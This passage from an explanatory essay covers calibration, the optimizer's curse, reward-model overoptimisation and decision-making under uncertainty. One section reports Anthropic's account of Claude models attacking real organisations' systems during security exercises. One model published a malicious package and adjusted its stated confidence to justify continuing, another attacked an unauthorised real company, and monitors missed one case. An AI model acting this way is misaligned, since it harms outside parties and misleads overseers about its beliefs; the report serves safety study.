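Sticking with a first guess after one bad result can be the right decision. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle in which they could calculate exactly when to switch. A player must open a chest and has a key and a hammer. In 95% of games the key works four times out of five and the hammer does nothing. In the other 5% the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. After k failures with the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lock has changed as

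0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

| Failures so far | Lock has changed (hammer works) | Key works on the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% |

An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models on nine million games by a scripted player that switched with the probabilities in the middle column. The models learned these probabilities well, giving the hammer a 22% chance after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only getting past the obstacle changed those figures to 10% and 77%. Both changes improved the models' decisions by making the better action more likely. But 77% no longer matches the 57% chance that the lock has changed, so it would be misleading to read it as the model's confidence that the lock has changed.

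The training also failed when the scripted games rarely showed a timely switch. When they showed one in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning can't reward an action that the model never tries. It kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and this cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

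More practice could overcome this. The algorithm learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem, so it needs groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. A run had an even chance of learning the switch after about 35 such groups. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare to learn.

The largest of these models had 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of about a hundred words, so the threshold of 35 won't carry over to commercial agents. The same mechanism might still affect them. If an agent's instructions were nearly always accurate in training, it may have had little practice at recognizing wrong ones.

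### Why guessing pays

A model may also state a falsehood confidently because its training rewarded guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

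Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual benchmarks discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of these was SWE-bench, where an agent scores only if its code passes the tests, so it would earn nothing for asking what an unclear bug report meant.

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess is worth p on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing pays however small p is. Now suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average value of answering becomes

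p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points. The pump's payoffs work in the same way: losing 100 against gaining 10 is a penalty of 10, which makes t equal to 10/11 and gives the same 9.1% limit on the probability of failure as before. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests state such a threshold in their instructions.

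This argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much those tests contribute to models' overconfidence. The penalty also works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right well. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that gave every fix a 77% chance of working when only 22% worked would answer every time and lose an average of 2.12 points per task.

The direct evidence on how later training affects calibration dates from 2023, when OpenAI published results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterward. Kaddour's results are more recent but cover only finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made the agents overconfident. The key-and-hammer puzzle shows how reinforcement learning could cause overconfidence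 while improving decisions, but whether this happens in current large models is an open question. But several later-training methods have made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

### Claude models that discounted signs of reality

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret on a practice machine. According to Anthropic's first account, in July, the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the internet available. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based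 on what Claude said about them.

The simulation reading was reasonable at the start, because the instructions stated it and the exercise did contain simulated machines. The models' handling of the later evidence needs explaining.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When it encountered a barrier against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It later described the scanners that inspected its package as a realistic part of the simulation.

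Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time and without the earlier conversation, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified a result as real in only 1% of its steps. In 72% it described the result as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the result was real.

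Part of that gap is justified. The copies had not spent hours in an exercise that was supposed to be simulated, and Anthropic asked them directly whether each result looked real. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should read a single ambiguous sign differently from someone without that reason. But many such signs together should weaken the expectation, and the opposite happened. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might, but by action 250 only about 15% did. The share later fell almost to zero, then rose again after the system replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time.

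In another incident, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system, while its own reasoning had put the figure at 31%. In 75% of Anthropic's reruns of this period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

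A perfect replica would look exactly like the real internet, so no observation could refute it. Assuming such a replica keeps the simulation theory consistent with the evidence, much as assuming a burnt-out bulb does for the light rule. But as Laudan pointed out, evidence can fit a theory without supporting it, and copying the entire internet for one exercise is far less plausible than a mistake in the network settings.

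### Mistaken belief or recklessness?

The other explanation is that the models were reckless and would have pursued the task whatever they believed about their surroundings. If a mistaken belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from there.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What the model did |
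|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network was real | Said much more often at one point that the target might be real (88% of reruns, up from about 11%), but continued about as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Backed off in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
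| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Continued to access the target in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Accessed the target in about 23% of reruns, mostly just to read pages |

For Mythos 5, the results point more to recklessness than to a simple mistake. Making the model doubt more that it was in a simulation did not make it more careful. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead. When Anthropic asked this question in cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It had learned nothing new before changing its answers, so it seems to have adjusted its estimates to fit what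 it already planned to do.

Complete indifference doesn't fit the results either, because the plain statement did stop the original upload, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it. Mythos 5 behaved as though it could continue as long as there was any doubt that a target was real. With the pump, that would mean running it until failure was certain.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools detected an internal signal that the surroundings were real. The translations can include made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

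Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It questioned this assumption in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. But every time Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded that nobody had. Its important assumption was that it had permission to attack, which it carelessly never checked.

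The research model's behavior depended more on what it inferred about its surroundings, but pressure to finish the task also seems to have mattered. When Anthropic told it that it could stop a broken exercise without penalty, it ended the exercise in every rerun within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

All these results warrant caution because Anthropic was investigating its own models and used other language models to classify much of what its models wrote. The reruns also began after the models had already made many of their choices. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

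Anthropic measured the effect of those earlier choices by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. As in the conversations Laban studied, the model's own recent text seems to have outweighed what the user had said.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show how they would treat a real target.

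Anthropic also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

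## Why does picking the best-looking action enlarge errors?

A wrong explanation does more harm when a system uses it to choose among many actions. Suppose a controller estimates the value of each action, and its errors for any one action average out to zero. The highest estimate will still be too high on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Say a controller must choose between two actions that are both truly worth 0, and its estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimates can be (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) or (−1, −1). The controller picks the action with the higher estimate, which is +1 in three of the four cases and −1 in the other, so the chosen action looks worth 0.5 on average. Neither estimate is biased, but the controller is more likely to choose an action when it overestimates that action's value.

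With more actions, a large positive error somewhere becomes more likely. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of actions, all truly worth 0 | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The effect is smaller when the actions differ more in true value, because a clearly better action usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. If three actions have true values one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average, and it belongs to the best action 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which their 2007 correction attributed to an error in their simulation.

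When every action is worth the same, picking an overestimated one gives a result below its estimate, but no worse than any other action would give. The mistake does more harm when there is a safe alternative. Suppose there are ten ways to run the pump, each truly worth −1, while stopping it is worth 0. With the same errors as before, a given way of running the pump looks better than stopping 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten looks better 82% of the time, and the controller then runs the pump at a loss.

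Economists call the same effect in auctions the "winner's curse". *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

### Correcting for the choice

The estimates above are right on average for a given true value. But a controller has only the estimate, so it needs the average true value of the actions that receive that estimate. Smith and Winkler propose calculating this average with Bayes' rule.

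Suppose the true values of similar actions follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and the estimates have independent normal errors with variance e². After an estimate V, the probability density of a true value μ is proportional to

exp[−(μ − m)²/2s²] × exp[−(V − μ)²/2e²].

The product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (μ − m)/s² = (V − μ)/e². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

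m + (V − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

If the two variances are equal, the correction moves each estimate halfway back to the prior mean. Suppose ten actions have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but that action's true value averages only 1.09.

When all the errors have the same variance, the correction keeps the actions in the same order and matters only for comparisons with an outside option, such as stopping the pump. When the variances differ, it can change which action ranks first. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as containing 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which has a standard deviation of about 8.2. All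 nine contain 45 coins, but one is labeled 60.

If boxes usually hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the formula lowers the 60 to 49.1, and the box with 50 wins. If the standard deviation is 10, the formula lowers the 60 only to 54, and the noisy box wins. The correction therefore depends on how accurate the prior is. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are also used to select the winner.

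The correction also fails if the estimates for the actions share an error. Suppose the controller compares ten running speeds on the morning when the pump vibrates with the light off, and uses the light rule for all of them. Under the light rule, running the pump is worth +8.9. If the vibration rule is right, the true value is −94.5, so every estimate is about 103 too high. Moving the estimates towards their average does not reduce that error, and only outside knowledge about vibrating pumps could.

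Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, observed both failures. They had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four versions and kept the best if it beat the current one on a set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh questions. The gap was 1 to 5 points with 256 test questions.

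Shrinking the measured gains removed most of the overstatement on average, but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings because the four versions shared an error. A rule that used a prior from an earlier pilot did significantly worse on maths problems than keeping the best scorer. The prior for those problems came from a single run. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions worked better and removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about six points.

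### Why searches find untested actions

Most of the examples so far give every action the same error, but estimates are usually worst where there are few data. Suppose each of 100 actions is truly worth 0. Ninety are well tested, with errors of 0.1, and ten are untested, with errors of 1. The best of the tested actions will look worth about 0.25 and the best of the untested ones about 1.54. An untested action will look best more than 99% of the time.

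When several explanations fit the data, they can disagree only about untested actions. Suppose the pump is vibrating with the light on, and the controller can disconnect the light. Under both rules, running the pump as it is has a value of −94.5. Under the light rule, applied literally, disconnecting the light and then running the pump has a value of +8.9. Nobody has tried this, so the log contains no evidence against that value. A search for the best action under the light rule will choose this action because the rule overestimates its value.

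Errors like this don't require noisy data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with an example, which we illustrate here with numbers. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited, error-free data on doses spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6, but it predicts the greatest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is 0. Fitting a second line to a separate sample would not reveal the problem, because the two lines would be identical.

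Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 places in the United States. They made each refugee's chance of finding work depend on the person and the place but not on how well the two matched, so no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate. As is common, they then trained a model to predict employment, used it to assign refugees, and used its predictions to estimate the improvement. The estimated gains were around 60%.

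Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75% with similar methods. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the teams has since established gains without relying on a model's predictions. But relying on such predictions is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to improve decisions and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened.

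### Values learned from fixed records

Reinforcement learning can pass these errors from one decision to another. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program values an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, Q is the estimated value, and γ is a discount factor below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the maximum is dangerous when the program learns only from fixed records. The maximum can pick an action that nobody took in that situation. If the estimate for that action is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

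Suppose ten equally good actions are available at every step, each value estimate has a new random error with standard deviation 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At the last step, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. At the step before, the error is nine tenths of that plus another 1.54. Over many steps, the total approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or 15.4. A program that could act would try the overvalued action and learn from the result, but a program limited to fixed records can't correct the error this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a remedy that lowers estimates where the data are sparse.

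### Optimising a learned reward

Language-model developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of strengthening this optimisation. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" quality of any answer, and trained smaller reward models on its labels.

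When they picked the best of n answers by a smaller model's score, true quality followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how strongly the choice favors high scores. It grows slowly, from about 1.2 for ten answers to 3.2 for 60,000. True quality therefore rises until d = α/2β and then falls, even as the smaller model's score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because strong optimisation finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. The straight line in the dose example fails in the same way. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because if the errors were independent and normal, the shrinkage formula would apply, and a higher score would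 always mean higher true quality on average, although by less than the score suggested.

Later work suggests that the fall is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns: true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines datasets with and without a decline and links the difference to the extremes of the reward distribution. If extreme errors are more common than extremely good answers, the top-scoring answer probably ranks first because of an error.

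More data help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's set-up with a much larger judge and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. For each reward model, they found the n that gave the highest true quality. The gain at that n grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to picking the largest of many random numbers using noisy comparisons, which is close to Smith and Winkler's original problem.

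### Did selection cause Zillow's losses?

In November 2021, the American property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to value homes, bought them quickly and resold them. Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), in *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, put the losses at roughly $500 million. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* gives a higher figure and argues that Zillow was almost bound to buy the homes it had most overvalued. Amit Seru of Stanford GSB explains that an owner who knows of a hidden flaw will gladly accept the price of an average home, while the owner of a better home will refuse. Although the sellers made the selection, the effect is similar to that of searching for the highest estimate.

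Suppose homes are worth $300,000, Zillow's offers are right on average with a standard deviation of $15,000, and owners accept any offer above the true value. Half of them will accept, and Zillow will overpay those owners by about $12,000 on average.

However, a company can allow for a steady loss of this kind by offering less. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. If the market slows unexpectedly, every recent offer is too high, so the offers share an error. According to a former employee cited in the *Free exchange* column, Zillow wanted about 50% of owners to accept, but in some recent months as many as 74% did. Selection alone would not raise that share, so the increase is a clue that the offers shared an error. In the example above, offers would have to rise by about $9,650 relative to true values for 74% of owners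 to accept, and the average overpayment would then be about $16,200.

Selection probably contributed to the losses, but it doesn't explain why they became unmanageable in 2021. Zillow's rivals Opendoor and Offerpad also bought from owners who knew more about their homes than the companies did, yet RSM, a consulting firm, says both reported encouraging earnings that month. RSM also blames Zillow's losses partly on shortages of repair workers and materials. A direct test of the selection argument would compare Zillow's valuation errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offers.

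### Probabilities for the chosen actions

Probabilities can be wrong in the same way as prices. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 actions a 5% probability of failure. Nine hundred of them are familiar and fail 2% of the time, while 100 are untested and fail 32% of the time. If the controller took every action once, about 18 familiar and 32 untested actions would fail. That total of 50 in 1,000 matches the predicted 5%, so the model is calibrated over the whole set.

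But the controller takes only the actions with the highest estimated output. Estimates for untested actions have the largest errors, so nearly all the actions it chooses are untested, and about 32% of them fail. With the pump's payoffs, an action that fails 5% of the time is worth +4.5 on average, while one that fails 32% of the time is worth −25.2.

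## Is a calibrated model safe to act on?

The controller in that example lost money even though its model was calibrated over the 1,000 actions as a whole. Engineers still have good reason to want calibration, because it gives a guarantee about decisions that holds for any payoffs.

### The case for calibration

Suppose a controller knows nothing about a pump except a model's forecast q, the probability that the pump will fail. If the model is calibrated, a fraction q of all the pumps with that forecast will fail. Running all of them therefore earns, on average,

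10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q.

Among the pumps with forecast q, an action's average payoff depends only on the fraction that fail, which is q if the model is calibrated. The controller would calculate the same payoff for a single pump by treating q as the true probability, so the action that looks best under the forecast is the best single action for the group. A rule that uses only the forecast can't distinguish between pumps in the group. It could choose actions at random, but its expected payoff would then be a weighted average of the actions' payoffs, which can't exceed the best one. This is true for every value of q, so no such rule earns more on average than treating the forecast as the true probability.

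Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives this proof for any number of outcomes and actions. He also points out that a calibrated model makes performance predictable. If the forecast is 1%, an operator can budget for 8.9 per pump and will average about that much over many pumps.

The proof doesn't depend on the pump's payoffs, so people with different stakes can share one forecast. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. That person should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone deciding whether to hold a party outdoors can use the same calibrated forecast with a different cut-off.

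### Calibrating for the decisions people face

Calibration is much harder to check when there are many possible outcomes, such as the different ways a pump can fail. If a model divides its probability among ten outcomes in steps of ten percentage points, it can give 92,378 different forecasts. Full calibration requires that, for each forecast, the outcomes occur as often as the model predicts, and few plants have enough records to check them all.

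Engineers usually test a weaker form of calibration, which only requires the most likely outcome to happen as often as predicted. Suppose a model of skin conditions gives a group of patients an 80% probability of having a harmless mole, and 80% of them do. Anywhere from none to all of the other 20% might have melanoma. A doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy needs to know how many do, and this test doesn't measure that.

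In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose decision calibration, a standard between these two. It starts from a set of decision problems, each with its own losses and its own best rule for acting on forecasts. When any of these rules is applied to any problem it fits, the average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the actual average loss.

Zhao and colleagues prove two guarantees for people who act on the forecasts. The first, accurate loss estimation, is that these people know their average loss in advance. The second, "no regret", is that they do at least as well by trusting the forecasts as by using any other rule in the set. This second guarantee holds because the real loss from each rule equals its calculated loss, and no rule in the set has a lower calculated loss than trusting the forecasts.

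The usual calibration check, which covers only the most likely outcome, tests decision calibration for one narrow problem, in which someone either names an outcome or answers "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. Zhao and colleagues' method adjusts a trained model to be decision calibrated for all problems with a limited number of actions, and the amount of data it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. In tests on pictures of skin lesions and everyday objects, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

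*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a controller should act as if its forecasts were exactly right even when it knows only that they pass the decision-calibration tests. This policy gives the highest payoff it can guarantee across every set of true probabilities consistent with those tests. Among the pumps it runs, the true failure rate must equal the average forecast, so its total payoff is the same for every such set. In one of those sets the forecasts are exactly right and no other policy can earn more, so no other policy can guarantee more.

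Anyone who relies on these guarantees needs to know which kind of calibration a model has. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system that estimates how likely Wisconsin students are to graduate from high school on time. Its probabilities didn't match the graduation rates, but the students it labeled "high risk" did graduate less often than the others. That may be enough for a school deciding whom to help first, but not for one that needs to know how many students will drop out.

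### What miscalibration costs

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, and further training can make their calibration worse, as it did with GPT-4. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that it can be a poor guide to how much people lose by relying on miscalibrated forecasts. In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, and it rains on 20% of those. On the other half the forecast is 60%, and it rains on 80%. The average gap is 20 points. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts, so they lose nothing from the error.

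A smaller gap between predicted and actual failure rates can cause a larger loss. If a model gives some pumps an 8% probability of failure and 10% of them fail, the controller runs pumps that it should stop, at an average loss of 1 each. If the model gives them 40% and only 20% fail, the controller still correctly stops them.

Hu and Wu therefore propose a measure called calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could gain by correcting the forecasts, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the expected calibration error is E, this loss lies between E² and 2E. The pump's payoffs span 110, so an expected calibration error of one percentage point lowers the average payoff per shift by at most 2 × 0.01 × 110 = 2.2. If a failure cost a million instead of 100, the limit would be about 20,000 per shift, so whether a calibration score is good enough depends on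 the stakes.

Engineers also have to estimate this loss from records, and Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that in general no finite number of records is enough. For example, if a model gives every case a slightly different probability, each forecast appears only once and there is no frequency to compare it with. Engineers can estimate the loss if they consider only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order or depart from it in limited ways. Gopalan and colleagues also show that two standard methods of recalibration do nearly as well as the best correction of this kind, whatever the payoffs. One is isotonic regression, which fits an order-preserving curve, and the other sorts forecasts into bins with equal numbers of cases.

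### Ten defective pumps in a thousand

Suppose 10 of 1,000 pumps have a hidden defect and are bound to fail, while the other 990 are bound to hold. A model that gives every pump a 1% probability of failure is perfectly calibrated, and it correctly forecasts an average payoff of 8.9. The controller runs all 1,000 pumps, including the 10 that fail.

Now suppose that 50 of the pumps are noisy, including eight of the ten defective ones. A model that used the noise would give each noisy pump a 16% probability of failure and each quiet one about 0.2%, so the controller would stop the noisy ones.

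| What the model can distinguish | Pumps stopped | Failures | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 8,900 |
| Noisy pumps from quiet ones | 50 | 2 | 9,280 |
| Every defective pump | 10 | 0 | 9,900 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated. The calibration guarantee covers only decision rules that use the forecast alone, so it doesn't rule out a more informative forecast. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration doesn't protect individual decisions either.

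Averages can also hide an error in one group. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If those patients are a small share of the data, the overall calibration error hardly shows the problem.

The best reply is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups, as well as overall. If "noisy pumps" is one of the groups, a model that gives every pump a 1% chance of failure is not multicalibrated, because 16% of the noisy pumps fail. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate, but multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups implies accuracy. Gopalan and Hu explain that such forecasts lead to losses about as low as those of the best model in a benchmark class, for a wide range of loss functions.

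Multicalibration also helps when a controller chooses among actions. In the example of 900 familiar actions and 100 untested ones, a model calibrated within each group would have given the untested actions a 32% probability of failure, and the controller would have had that estimate before it chose them.

Someone still has to choose the groups, and the records have to contain whatever distinguishes them. If the defect is a crack that no sensor detects, every group that engineers can define may have a failure rate close to 1%. Running all 1,000 pumps is then the right decision given what anyone knows. But an extra sensor that found the cracks would be worth up to 1,000, and engineers couldn't learn that from even a perfect calibration score.

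### Cases outside the records

Multicalibration protects small groups less than large ones. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) formally defines it by multiplying the error within each group by the group's share of all cases and requiring the result to stay below a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the pump vibrates with the light off on one shift in 2,000. Forecasts for those shifts can be wrong by 100 percentage points and still meet this definition.

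The pump's log has no shifts in which the pump vibrated with the light off, so a calibration check on the log can't rule out any forecast for them. The logistic model is calibrated on its records, yet it gives a 1.6% probability of failure for such a shift, while the vibration rule implies 99.9%.

Engineers can recalibrate once new kinds of cases start to arrive, and they need only a few when a forecast is badly wrong. If the 1.6% forecast were correct, three failures in three such shifts would have a probability of about four in a million. Three failed pumps would therefore be enough to reject the forecast, but by then the failures would have cost 300.

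A standard correction may still not repair the model. Suppose the vibration rule is right, and engineers collect equal numbers of shifts with only the vibration and shifts with only the light.

| Signal | Model's forecast of failure | Actual failure rate | Best order-preserving correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 1.6% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Light only | 98.4% | 0.1% | 50% |

The model ranks the two kinds of shift in the wrong order. A correction that preserves the order of the forecasts can't reverse that ranking, so at best it can give both kinds the same probability. The controller would then stop the pump in both cases, which prevents the failures but gives up a payoff of 10 on nearly every shift with only the light on. Calibrating each kind of shift separately would recover the correct probabilities.

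Online calibration offers a much stronger guarantee. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated over a long sequence of events without assuming anything about how the events arise, even if an adversary chooses them. The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise the adversary could keep the weather dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was above 50% and make it rain whenever it was not. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose calibration decision loss after T rounds is at most roughly proportional to log T/√T. Making that limit ten times smaller takes somewhat more than 100 times as many rounds.

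This result covers any distribution shift, but it suits a weather forecaster better than a pump controller. The forecaster sees every day whether it rained, but if a controller stops the pump, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, so serious mistakes can still happen early on. That is acceptable if each mistake means someone gets wet in the rain, but much less so if a single mistake destroys the plant.

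### Disasters too rare to count

Suppose each trial of an action independently causes harm with probability p. The probability of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. After such a run, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made it less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can rule out values of p above about 3/n. After 300 harmless trials, the risk per trial could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million harmless trials.

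How much evidence a decision requires depends on how bad a failure would be. If running the pump gains 10 when it works and loses L when it fails, the expected gain is positive only when the probability of failure is below 10/(10 + L).

| Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable probability | Harmless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 11 | 32 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
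| 10,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

For an ordinary pump, 32 shifts are enough, but for the worst failures, testing by experience is itself dangerous. If the true probability is one in a million, three million trials will cause three disasters on average. If one happens during the test, supporting the same limit on the probability takes about 4.7 million trials.

Suppose one model gives a pump a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, and another gives it a one-in-10,000 chance. A series of 1,000 harmless runs has a probability of 99.9% under the first model and 90% under the second, so it hardly favors either, and both would look well calibrated. But if each run gains 10 and a failure loses a million, the expected value of running the pump is about +9 if the first model is right and −90 if the second is.

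Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by breaking a disaster into more common events. Suppose it happens only if a valve jams and an alarm fails. About 3,000 trials of each part without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on that part's failure probability. If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is at most one in a million, and the engineers need 6,000 trials instead of three million.

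The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the valve and the alarm fail independently. If hot oil jams the valve and also damages the alarm, the alarm might fail in half the cases where the valve jams, and the combined risk could be as high as 1 in 2,000. Engineers could test the alarm by jamming the valve on purpose, but the alarm would probably work if they used cool oil. The estimate depends on knowledge of how the plant works, which calibration on past records can't replace.

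### Forecasts that change what happens

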